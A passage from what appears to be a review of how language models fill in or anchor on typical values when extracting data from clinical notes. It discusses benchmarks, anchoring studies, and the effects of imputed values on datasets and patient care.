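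A model can also use general medical knowledge to add an entire diagnosis. Brens and colleagues compared their system with a plain version of the model, which had one worked example but no schema or list of candidate medical codes. One note contained a single raised blood pressure reading and didn't mention hypertension, which is long-term high blood pressure. The plain model recorded hypertension as a diagnosis, while the full system recorded only the measurement. A single reading doesn't establish hypertension, because pain, stress or illness can raise blood pressure temporarily.

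This seems to conflict with Usman's result, because here the model with the stricter format produced the output more faithful to the note. But the FHIR schema allowed a record with no diagnoses, so the model did not have to add one. The full system also looked up candidate codes for terms found in the note and told the model not to invent others, which probably helped. The example shows the error but not how often it occurs, because Brens and colleagues mark figures in their results tables as placeholders for experiments they have not yet run.

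Additional training on a narrow type of document can make certain details even more likely to appear. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* concerns reports on removing blood clots from the brain's arteries after a stroke. In four models trained on such reports, 23% to 25% of outputs contained hallucinations. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body, and another 31% named the wrong vessel as reopened. The researchers suspect that the models confuse these terms because they appear so often in the reports. The models were mostly small and were writing summaries, and many of the errors changed a detail that the report did give, so the figures don't show how often the models filled in missing details.

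Older evidence from another kind of document shows a similar problem. In *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for extracting data from published reports of clinical studies, covering literature up to the autumn of 2024. Seventeen of the 117 publications they included used large language models. The review describes models that made up the number of participants or guessed other facts about a trial. Models trained on reports of clinical trials also invented trial-like details when they processed studies that weren't trials. Like a model that fills in a drug's usual dose, these models had learned what such a report normally contains and supplied it where it was missing. But they date from 2024 or earlier, and journal articles are much tidier than nursing notes.

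### If the instruction is deleted

Deleting the published prompt's sentence about attaching values would remove one of the five routes. The model could still copy from the typical-value list or from the numbers in the worked example. The output format would remain only a minor risk, since it allows empty brackets. Deleting the list would remove another route, but no edit to a prompt can remove what a model learned in training. In the EHRCon work, for example, models added units without being asked.

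*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much models still invent under such conditions. It gave four models 200 handwritten prescriptions from clinics in India, three times each. The prompt had a schema but no worked examples or typical values, and it let the models return a blank. Human annotators had marked which fields each prescription left empty. Any invention therefore had to come from the format or from training.

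| Model | Share of blank fields filled | Invented clinical entries per prescription |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 1.5 |

The first column includes clinical details and administrative ones, such as the prescriber's registration number. The last column covers entries such as diagnoses, symptoms, vital signs and recommended tests, but not drugs.

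These rates are far higher than the 0.13% in CliniCIRCA, partly because the denominator includes only fields that should have stayed blank, and partly because the material is harder. Some of the extra entries may be misread handwriting or text that the model put in the wrong field, and typed notes would avoid much of this. The models were also supposed to infer one field, the drug's active ingredient, from the brand name, which may have made them more likely to supply other details from general knowledge. Even so, the benchmark shows that leading models of 2026 still fill some blanks on a medical form when nothing in the prompt suggests a value.

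### Whether stronger models side with the note

A capable model might resolve the published prompt's contradictions in favour of the note and leave the dose empty.

Several results support this view. In *Infherno* (2025), which also converts clinical notes into FHIR, every model tested fabricated very little, and the main weakness was missed information. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a field that wasn't there in 21 of 864 cases (2.4%) on synthetic breast cancer reports. Most of these errors involved vague wording. The copying experiments also fit, since the newer Qwen3-8B copied much less than the Pythia models, which are several years old, although the two differ in many ways besides age.

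Other results suggest that using a stronger model isn't enough to solve the problem. In *Structured Transformation of Unstructured Prostate MRI Reports Using Large Language Models*, the best model scored 98.6% on average, yet some of the models tried to infer the dimensions of the prostate. Murin ran the same three prompts with a small and a full-sized version of GPT-5.4 on 1,500 discharge summaries. Agreement between the prompts on the 17 clinical flags was nearly the same for both versions, with a median kappa of 0.69 and 0.68. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.) The larger model was more consistent on some flags and less consistent on others, so overall it did not make the choice between "no" and "not documented" more stable.

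A model that is stronger at reading difficult handwriting can be weaker at leaving blank fields empty. In RxScribe Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 attempted the most handwriting that was difficult but legible, giving answers for about 80% of those fields. They also filled the most blanks. GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.2 left more blanks empty but skipped more of the difficult entries. A hospital that picked a model for how much it could read might end up with more invented values.

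None of these studies put a request for typical values in the same prompt as an example that copies from the note. The closest test of conflicting signals is Usman's, which combined the form that required an answer with the instruction not to infer sentiment. The instruction made no difference for four of the six models. GPT-5.5 still invented an answer every time, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, went from inventing one every time to returning only nulls. There were only ten trials per model, but the results suggest that a model's size doesn't predict which signal it follows. Unlike Usman's instruction, the one in the published prompt asks for typical values, so a model that follows instructions more faithfully could fabricate more doses, unless it also recognises that the prompt's writers probably didn't mean it literally.

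## How a typical value can displace what the note says

A list of typical values can also cause errors when the note contains evidence of the actual value. Suppose a nurse gave 15 mEq of potassium chloride, an unusual dose, and the scanned note has a smudge over the second digit. A model given a list of common doses might record 10 mEq. This is an anchored value, meaning one that the model has shifted toward a typical value despite some evidence in the note.

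The invented examples below show four situations in which this could happen.

| Evidence in the note | Example | Possible anchored entry | What the note supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual value | "Potassium chloride 15 mEq" | 10 mEq | 15 mEq |
| Number without a unit | "Weight 90", for a very small adult | 90 kg | 90, unit not documented |
| Garbled figure | "Potassium chloride 1? mEq" | 10 mEq | A dose starting with 1 |
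| Conflicting readings | Heart rate 118 on one line and 80 on another, both at 8 a.m. | 80 | Both readings |

Filling in the missing unit could do the most harm. If the nurse meant 90 pounds, which is about 41 kg, a dose calculated from an extracted weight of 90 kg would be more than twice what it should be.

### Anchoring in people and in models

Psychologists have studied anchoring since the 1970s. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a bias in which an arbitrary starting value shifts people's later estimates toward it. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested models in the same way as people. They might ask whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then ask how many there are. The usual measure compares the answers after a high anchor with those after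 a low one:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

In a language model, anchoring means only that the outputs show this pattern. It doesn't imply that the model has the same bias as a person. Bose (2026) makes the same distinction in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Unlike a random number, how often hospitals give 10 mEq is evidence about what a smudged dose might be, so some shift toward that dose can be reasonable.

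Anchoring displaces a dose that the note gives, so leaving the field blank would lose information. This differs from copying in a typical dose when the note gives none, in which case the field should be blank. Anchoring is also harder to notice, because the entry's line number leads to a passage that does give a dose, and 10 looks like a plausible reading of it.

### Working through a smudged dose

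A simple model shows how a common value can win even when the note favours a rare one. Each candidate value gets a weight:

weight = fit to the note × frequency in the population

Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining new evidence with what was already known. Suppose the smudged digit must be a 0 or a 5 and looks a bit more like a 5. Suppose also that half of all recorded doses are 10 mEq and only 5% are 15 mEq.

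| Dose | Fit | Frequency | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mEq | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 13% |
| 10 mEq | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 87% |

The smudge looks more like 15 than 10, but 10 is ten times as common, so the model gives 10 a probability of 0.20/0.23, or about 0.87. For 15 to be more probable, the smudge would have to fit 15 more than ten times as well as it fits 10. If the note clearly shows 15, the probability of 10 is practically zero, even though 10 is more common.

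If the frequencies are right, 10 is the better guess. Among 1,000 notes with this smudge, about 870 patients would have received 10 mEq and 130 would have received 15, so a program that always entered 10 would be right far more often than one that went by the shape of the digit and entered 15.

But the program that always enters 10 gets all 130 unusual patients wrong and never enters 15 for a smudged note. Those patients matter clinically because a doctor may have chosen an unusual dose for someone with poor kidney function, or the dose may have been a mistake that somebody needs to find. In EHR-INSPECTOR, an anchored 10 could match a 10 in the prescription table and hide that the nurse wrote 15.

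The frequency may also come from the wrong group. Kwon and colleagues count values across the whole database, but a doctor reading the smudged dose would want to know which doses are common in patients like this one. If 10 and 15 were equally common among patients with the same kidney function, 15 would be the better guess because the smudge looks more like 15.

Language models don't necessarily weigh evidence this way, but anchors affect the probabilities they assign. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how numerical anchors changed the probabilities of candidate answers in six open-source models. Most shifts were in the expected direction, but their size varied a lot between models.

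A model might also count the same evidence twice, because it has already learned from its training data that 10 mEq is common and the list repeats that information. If it applied the frequencies in the table twice, the weights would be 0.0015 for 15 and 0.10 for 10, and the probability of 10 would rise from 87% to 98.5%.

### Clinical evidence

No published experiment seems to have compared how a model extracts an unusual or garbled dose from a note with and without a list of typical doses. The clinical studies of bias mostly concern diagnosis and treatment advice. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested models on short case descriptions designed to trigger ten biases and found that the models' biases could be larger than those of practising clinicians.

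*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis for themselves. The suggestions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by 39 points in ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Errors matched the patient's suggestion 47% of the time for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 81% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with the 33% expected by chance. So the suggestion made the models more likely to give that particular wrong answer, and a typical dose might do the same. But these are old models, and diagnosing a patient leaves much more room for judgement than copying a number.

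The best evidence on drug doses is older still. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what models do when a document contradicts what they learned in training. Of its 1,294 questions, 249 were about drug doses and came from UpToDate, a reference website for clinicians. The models answered each question first from memory and then with a document in the prompt, in which the correct dose might have been multiplied by anything from 0.1 to 10.

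One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o said 20 from memory. With a document in the prompt, it accepted some figures and rejected others:

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected the most extreme figures, but it also rejected 12 mg while accepting 45 mg, which is further from 20 mg. Across the whole benchmark, though, models were less likely to accept a figure the further it was from their own answer and the more confident they had been in that answer.

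A model extracting data should report what the note contains, even if it would make sense to reject the same value when asked for a drug's maximum dose. If a nurse wrote that a patient received 300 mg, the extracted value should be 300 mg, and somebody should urgently check whether it is true. A model that changed it to 20 mg would hide either an overdose or a serious documentation error.

Across all six subjects, when the document was wrong and the model's own answer had been right, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Wu and colleagues count this as a bias toward the document, so Claude Opus did better on their test. The ranking might be reversed for extraction, where the model is supposed to reproduce the document even when it looks wrong. However, the questions were about general facts, so these rates don't show what the models would have done if asked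 to report the document's contents.

When the document was right and the model's own answer had been wrong, the six models kept that answer in only 4% to 7% of cases. But doses were harder than most subjects. With a correct document in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 86% of the dose questions correctly and Claude Opus 83%, compared with at least 99% of the questions about names. The results don't show how many of the wrong doses came from memory and how many from misreading the document or the question.

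The more recent *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) covers the same problem in summaries. One of its categories is for summaries that silently replace a claim in the source. In one example, a document gives a probability as 0.9 and the summary reports that a study confirmed a value of 0.14. Another category is for summaries that repeat the claim accurately and add a separate note that it may be wrong. An extraction program should do the equivalent with an unusual dose, recording 15 mEq and marking it as unusual.

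### How strongly numbers pull

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on questions chosen because models were unlikely to know the answers. They counted a question as anchored if the anchor's effect was both statistically significant and large. Between 22% and 61% of questions met this standard, depending on the model, and the two reasoning models had the lowest rates.

The anchor's effect depended on whether it was relevant. An unrelated anchor, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight, affected Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, on only 5% of questions. The figure was 33% when the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. A list of usual doses for the same drug is clearly relevant, so a model's ability to ignore random numbers is weak evidence that it would ignore the list.

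Irrelevant numbers also seem to have little effect on newer models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used anchors 1.5 times higher or lower than the true answer and described them as the output of a random-number generator. The anchors shifted the answers of gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only slightly. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95, so its answers followed the anchors almost completely. Jhang's screening suggested that gpt-6.1-sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, which may partly explain its small shift.

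A model's knowledge seems to make a large difference to how much it anchors. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, on questions about real facts and about invented quantities. The anchoring index was exactly zero for the real facts and close to 1 for the invented quantities. Bose points out that following the anchor may be rational when it is the only information available.

This fits the smudge calculation. A clearly typed "15 mEq" is strong evidence, like a fact the model knows, so a capable model will probably copy it correctly. A smudged digit or a missing unit leaves the model much less certain, and the list could then determine its answer. However, earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that models can also resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and follow one when they are right but unsure.

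### When the text and the number are both in the prompt

Unlike most of these experiments, the extraction prompt that Kwon and colleagues published gives the model both competing sources, the note and the typical values. In the anchoring studies, the model usually had to answer from memory, with no text that contained the answer. In ClashEval, the document was in the prompt but the competing answer came from training. A general preference for the prompt over memory therefore doesn't show whether the model will follow the note or the typical values.

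*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to this situation. Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages from essays, and some versions of the prompt stated how many errors the passage contained. Yang compared prompts that overstated the number by two with prompts that understated it by two, a difference of four.

| Model | Change in errors reported |
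|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 |

The GPT and Claude models followed the stated number of errors almost completely, although they could have checked it against the passage. In one case, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation. The Gemini models' counts changed little, but they were too low under every prompt, so Yang doesn't treat this result as evidence that the models resist the stated number.

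In a second test on 83 passages, telling the models the true number of errors raised their average score for reporting the right number by 0.22, but their average score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. The models mostly adopted the number without finding many more of the errors. A list of typical values could likewise make a model's doses look more accurate without helping it read the notes any better.

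*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that grade text. Seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score. The largest shift was about 0.7 points, in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Those prompts also differed in other wording, so the earlier score may not account for the whole shift.

Both results probably overstate the risk for a clearly written dose, because copying a typed dose doesn't require the judgement that counting errors or grading text does. Yang's prompt also stated "exactly" how many errors the passage had, while a list of typical values describes other patients. But that difference is less clear in the published extraction prompt, which calls its list an "answer key". Yang also couldn't separate anchoring from following the prompt, and the same ambiguity would arise with an answer key.

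### Telling a model to ignore the anchor

General warnings about cognitive biases have done little to reduce them. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) gave an OpenAI model ten clinical cases with and without a request to keep such biases in mind. With the warning, its answers were 50% longer and mentioned cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9% and none of the biases disappeared. A doctor might well trust the longer answers more, even though they were nearly as biased.

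Huang and colleagues had no more success when they asked two small models to think carefully before answering. The share of anchored questions rose slightly, from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 43% in Qwen2.5 7B. When the models had to set out a standard for their answer before giving it, the share fell to 24.7% in Llama but stayed at about 41% in Qwen.

Asking for several answers can help one model and harm another. Jhang asked each model for five estimates with weights and averaged them, which reduced Qwen3-8B's index from about 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

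An instruction that says exactly what to ignore may work better, at least in recent models. In another of Jhang's experiments, models estimated how likely an outcome was, then learned that it had happened and estimated the original probability again. People tend to raise their estimates in this situation. When told to set the outcome aside, gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates the second time. Removing that instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high reasoning setting, by 0.9 points. These effects are modest, and the models had to ignore an event rather than a number. Jhang also cites experiments by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models still followed numerical hints despite instructions to ignore them.

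ClashEval offers some support for telling the model which source to use. GPT-4 followed the document more often when the prompt told it to adhere strictly to the text and not to rely on previous knowledge, and less often when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement. A prompt with a typical-value list could similarly tell the model to take every value from the note and use the list only to recognise what kind of value to expect. Telling it not to rely on previous knowledge would not be enough, because the list is part of the prompt.

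EHR-INSPECTOR's last prompt tells the model to go only by what the note explicitly states. But if a typical value had already led the model to extract the smudged dose as 10, the model would have to reread the dose with that 10 beside the note. This is closer to Yang's experiment than the original list was, because the number now appears to describe the text the model is checking.

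## What typical values do to datasets and clinical decisions

Checking a single filled-in dose requires finding out what the patient received, but the effect on a whole dataset is easier to work out. Suppose a researcher uses a language model to extract 1,000 mentions of potassium chloride from a hospital's notes. The notes give the dose for 600 and omit it for the other 400. In both groups, half of the true doses are 20 mEq, 30% are 40 mEq and 20% are 10 mEq, so the true average is 24 mEq.

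### A thousand potassium doses

If the model fills all 400 gaps with 20 mEq, the most common dose, it is right 200 times. Of the other patients, 120 received 40 mEq and 80 received 10 mEq. The table shows how this affects the dataset. Its last column is for a model that chooses 20, 40 and 10 in proportion to how common they are.

| | True doses (1,000) | Stated doses only (600) | Gaps filled with 20 | Gaps filled with varied common doses |
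|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, mEq | 24 | 24 | 22.4 | 24 |
| Standard deviation | 11.1 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 11.1 |
| Standard error that software would report | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with blood potassium | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Filled doses that are right | – | – | 50% | 38% |

Filling missing values with 20 lowers the average because 20 is below it, and reduces the spread because 700 of the 1,000 rows now contain the same number. The median stays at 20, so a researcher who checked only the median would miss both changes.

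The guessed doses distort the confidence interval more than they distort the average. The 600 stated doses alone give a 95% confidence interval of 23.1 to 24.9 mEq for the average dose. The filled dataset gives an interval of 21.9 to 22.9 mEq, which excludes the true average. This interval is narrower because the software counts the 400 guesses as measurements.

The correlation row assumes that patients with less potassium in their blood tend to get larger doses. A filled dose of 20 is the same whatever the patient's potassium, so the relationship looks weaker than it is. Varying the filled doses restores the average and the spread, but it weakens the correlation further and makes fewer doses correct. Every way of choosing from the list has this problem, because the list contains no information about the patient.

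Some results would still be nearly right. For example, if the researcher used the dose to predict the patient's next potassium level in a simple regression, the slope would be only about 5% too small.

Typical values can make differences between groups look larger or smaller than they are. Suppose the true average dose is 28 mEq on one ward and 20 mEq on another, and nurses on both wards document 60% of doses. Filling in 20 mEq for each undocumented dose would reduce the difference between the averages from 8 mEq to 4.8 mEq.

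Filling in typical values can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose the 1,000 mentions come equally from two wards with the same true doses, but nurses document 90% of doses on one and 30% on the other. The filled averages would be 23.6 and 21.2 mEq. That difference is more than four times its standard error, so the researcher would report it as statistically significant, although the wards differ only in how often nurses document doses. *Missing continuous outcomes under covariate dependent missingness in cluster randomised trials* warns that in clinical trials, filling gaps with each group's average also leads to too many false positives.

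### Why the gaps are there

The example assumes that the undocumented doses follow the same pattern as the stated ones, which is often untrue. Sterne, White and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research*, use blood pressure to explain three kinds of missing data. If readings are missing because a machine broke, they should resemble the rest, and statisticians call them missing completely at random. If they are missing mostly for younger people, who have lower blood pressure, an analyst who knows everyone's age can correct for it. Statisticians call this missing at random, even though the missing readings are related to age. But people with high blood pressure may also skip appointments because they have headaches. Their readings are missing not at random, because whether a reading is missing depends on the blood pressure itself, even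 after the analyst accounts for everything else.

A nurse might leave out a dose because it was routine. Suppose 90% of the 400 undocumented doses were 20 mEq, 5% were 40 mEq, and 5% were 10 mEq. The true average for all 1,000 mentions would then be 22.6 mEq. Filling the gaps with 20 mEq would give an average of 22.4 mEq, which is closer than the 24 mEq average of the stated doses alone.

Nurses might instead leave out doses mainly in emergencies, when patients need more potassium. If 60% of the undocumented doses were 40 mEq, 30% were 20 and 10% were 10, the true average would be 26.8, well above the average in the filled dataset. The filled dataset would be the same in both cases. Sterne and colleagues point out that observed data can't show whether values are missing at random or not at random, so somebody would have to look up the missing doses elsewhere, such as in the prescription table.

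Whether a value was recorded at all can be informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared three-year survival between patients who had the test and those who didn't, allowing for age, sex and race. For 233 of the tests, having had the test was associated with whether the patient survived, whatever the result. Patients who had the test were more likely to have died for 211 of these, and more likely to be alive for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

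The time of a test was often more informative than its result. Three years later, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were alive, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The researchers also compared predictions based on timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test) with predictions based on the result. Timing gave the better prediction for 118 of the 174 tests for which either helped.

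These models were deliberately simple, and Agniel and colleagues don't expect one built at their two hospitals to work elsewhere. Some of the effect of the hour may also be biological, since certain measurements vary over the day. But it's hard to dispute that doctors order tests for reasons related to how ill the patient is.

If an extraction program enters a typical white blood cell count for a patient whose note doesn't mention one, the dataset shows a normal result for a test that perhaps nobody ordered. A researcher predicting survival could have used the missing value as a clue, but not once the program has filled it in. The clue is weaker in notes than in the laboratory tables that Agniel and colleagues used, because a doctor may order a test and not mention it in the note. Recording the value as "not documented" still preserves this weaker clue.

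### Typical of which patients?

A list of typical values reflects the records used to build it. Kwon and colleagues built their lists from MIMIC-III, so they show what was common in one hospital's intensive care more than a decade ago. A general ward or an outpatient clinic would have different common values, and the same hospital might too if its doctors now prescribe differently.

The program also counts records rather than patients, which gives more weight to people with many records, who tend to be the sickest. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Anaesthetists grade patients' health from class 1, for a healthy person, to class 4, for someone whose illness is a constant threat to life. Patients in class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, and nearly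 seven times as many days with medication orders. If one patient in six were in class 4 and the rest in class 1, the class 4 patients would account for about half of all days with laboratory results.

Uneven sampling has misled researchers before. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes an apparent daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

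Units are another source of error. Twenty milliequivalents of potassium chloride is about 1.5 grams, so a hospital that records this drug in grams would list 1.5 where one that uses milliequivalents would list 20. If a database combines data from both hospitals, both numbers could appear on the same list without units to tell them apart.

A value can even be common because staff find it convenient to write down. In *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, Badawy, Nguyen and Clark (2017) examined breathing rates from 36,966 stays at six hospitals. On 75% of hospital days, the highest rate that staff recorded was 18 or 20 breaths a minute. Heart rates, which machines measure, had a much more natural spread. Breathing rates varied surprisingly little even among patients with respiratory failure on the day before they moved to intensive care. The researchers concluded that staff were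 often estimating the rate instead of counting breaths, and using 18 or 20 to mean "normal".

They had no independent measurement to prove it. A smaller project, *Improving respiratory rate accuracy* (2019), compared recorded rates with careful counts. Staff on one hospital unit recorded a rate within two breaths of the careful count only 36% of the time. This rose to 58% after staff were retrained and timers were put on the equipment carts.

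A typical-value list for breathing rate would therefore probably have 18 and 20 at or near the top. If a model used them to fill gaps, it would add more of the same estimates to the data. The problem could get worse if a hospital stored the output in its database and later rebuilt the list from it. In the potassium example, the share of doses equal to 20 mEq rises from 50% to 70% after one round of filling, so 20 would look even more typical in the next list.

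### When filling a gap is defensible

Multiple imputation would handle the 1,000 potassium doses much better than adding a typical value. If the stated doses were the only information about the patients, 20 completed datasets would give an average dose of about 24, with a variance of about 0.124 within datasets (*W*) and about 0.083 between them (*B*). Rubin's rules then give a total variance of 0.124 + 1.05 × 0.083 = 0.211, or a standard error of 0.46.

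That is almost the same as the 0.45 from the 600 stated doses alone, so imputation here isn't misleading but adds nothing. It becomes useful when the analyst has other facts about each patient that help predict the dose, such as blood potassium and kidney function.

Imputation can also fail badly. Sterne and colleagues describe the development of QRISK, a tool that predicts heart disease and stroke. In the published model, cholesterol was surprisingly unrelated to risk. About 70% of patients had no value for HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind. The researchers had imputed cholesterol without using information on who later developed heart disease, and the imputed figures also produced some extreme ratios. The expected relation was clear among patients with complete data, and it reappeared after the researchers improved the imputation. They could check the result against complete data because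 they still knew which cholesterol values were real.

*Recovery of information from multiple imputation* recommends analyzing the complete cases alongside any imputation. For the potassium doses, the complete cases would average 24, against 22.4 with the filled values included, and the difference would immediately raise suspicion. But a researcher couldn't run this analysis if the filled values in the dose column weren't marked.

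Language models can also impute missing values. In *Leveraging Large Language Models (LLMs) for Missing Data Imputation*, Somavanshi and Langerman hid 10% to 90% of the values in selected columns of the records of 1,200 intensive-care patients who had had a cardiac arrest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the hidden numbers about as accurately as MissForest, a method based on decision trees, and more accurately than MICE, the standard software for multiple imputation.

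The comparison is a little unfair to MICE. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (2026) points out that MICE is a family of methods, some much better than others, and Somavanshi and Langerman used only the default settings. They also scored each method by how far its values were from the true ones. This favours a single best guess over the deliberately varied values that multiple imputation needs, just as always entering 20 gets more potassium doses right than varying the dose. They hid values at random from complete patient records, so the test doesn't show how well any of the methods would work when the sickest patients' records are missing different values from everyone else's.

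Information from the same patient can be much more useful than information from a similar patient. In *Filling the gaps*, Choi, Long and Getzen used notes from two years of visits to try to predict which of 6,070 patients would die within a year. Many patients had six-month periods with no visit. Choi and colleagues filled these gaps in several ways and measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

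| What went into the gap | AUC, first prediction model | AUC, second prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| A note from the most similar other patient | 0.683 | 0.725 |
| A note that GPT-4 wrote from the patient's own notes | 0.785 | 0.817 |

Filling gaps with another patient's data was worse than entering zeros, even though the program chose the closest match on diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs. Using a list of the most common values is cruder still, because it doesn't match patients at all. Notes written by GPT-4 helped, but they described visits that hadn't taken place. Such notes are acceptable as a hidden step in a prediction program, but would be dangerous if somebody filed them in a patient's record.

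Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025) give a good example of careful gap-filling in *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*. They wanted to calculate an index of the body's wear and tear from ten measurements, each classed as healthy or unhealthy, but most patients lacked several of them. Clinicians therefore listed diagnoses that would imply an unhealthy value. Diabetes, for instance, implies an unhealthy result for haemoglobin A1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels.

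A program then searched each patient's diagnosis codes for these terms. Lotspeich and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to suggest more terms, without showing it any patient data. When the model had only the names of the measurements, it suggested 656 terms, which filled just three gaps. With the clinicians' terms as examples, it suggested 950 terms, which matched 275 codes in the patients' records. Two clinicians reviewed those codes, and 243 were approved by at least one of them.

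Lotspeich and colleagues checked the program against reviewers who had spent 100 hours reading the charts of 100 patients. These patients had 413 missing measurements. The reviewers and the final version of the program each filled in 45 of them.

The totals match, but the program and the reviewers didn't always fill the same gaps. For C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, the clinicians' original terms filled 38 gaps and the reviewers only 10. Those terms included "infection", but the reviewers had sometimes decided that an infection, such as a urinary tract infection, wasn't relevant. The final version left out such diagnoses but still filled 28 gaps. At least 18 of its 45 values were therefore for gaps that the reviewers had left empty, and the reviewers filled others that the program didn't. The method can enter only "unhealthy" values, which raises the index. When Lotspeich and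 colleagues applied it to all 1,000 patients in the study, it filled 531 of 4,009 gaps, and the median index rose from 0.333 to 0.375.

Strictly speaking, these values are inferred rather than imputed, because each is based on a diagnosis of the same patient. The program left 87% of the gaps empty and added no made-up numbers. Anyone who disagrees with a diagnosis on the list can remove it and run the program again, and the chart reviews show roughly how often the program is wrong. A potassium dose taken from a list of typical values has no evidence from the patient, no open method and no error estimate to support it.

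### Decisions about one patient

Errors that average out across a dataset are sometimes tolerable in research, but not when a doctor is treating one patient. Of the 400 patients whose dose the model filled in, 120 received twice as much potassium as the record shows. If a doctor relied on the record and ordered more, the patient's blood potassium could rise high enough to cause a fatal heart rhythm. Another 80 patients received half the recorded dose, so a doctor might wrongly conclude that the treatment wasn't working.

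A filled-in breathing rate can affect a clinical decision by changing a patient's early warning score, which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. According to *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals*, the National Early Warning Score gives no points for 12 to 20 breaths a minute and three points for 25 or more. If a patient was breathing 26 times a minute and a model filled in 20, the score would be three points too low. The Modified Early Warning Score, as Badawy and colleagues describe it, gives no points for 9 to 14 breaths and one point for 15 to 20. With that score, filling in 20 for a patient who was breathing 14 times a minute would add a point and might set off a false alarm.

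Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, measured what happens when software fills the gaps in such scores with normal values. The study covered six calculators that emergency doctors use:

- HEART, for chest pain
- CURB-65, for pneumonia
- qSOFA, for suspected sepsis
- PERC and Wells, for a blood clot in the lung
- Cockcroft-Gault, which estimates kidney function so that doctors can adjust drug doses

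Vera Zúñiga generated 200 artificial patients for each calculator, left out each input with a probability of 30%, and balanced the sample so that in half of the 1,200 cases the remaining facts weren't enough to determine the patient's risk category. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a note for each patient, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the inputs. Haiku marked each input as present, absent or unknown and supported the label with an exact quote from the note. If the quote didn't match the note, the program changed the input to unknown.

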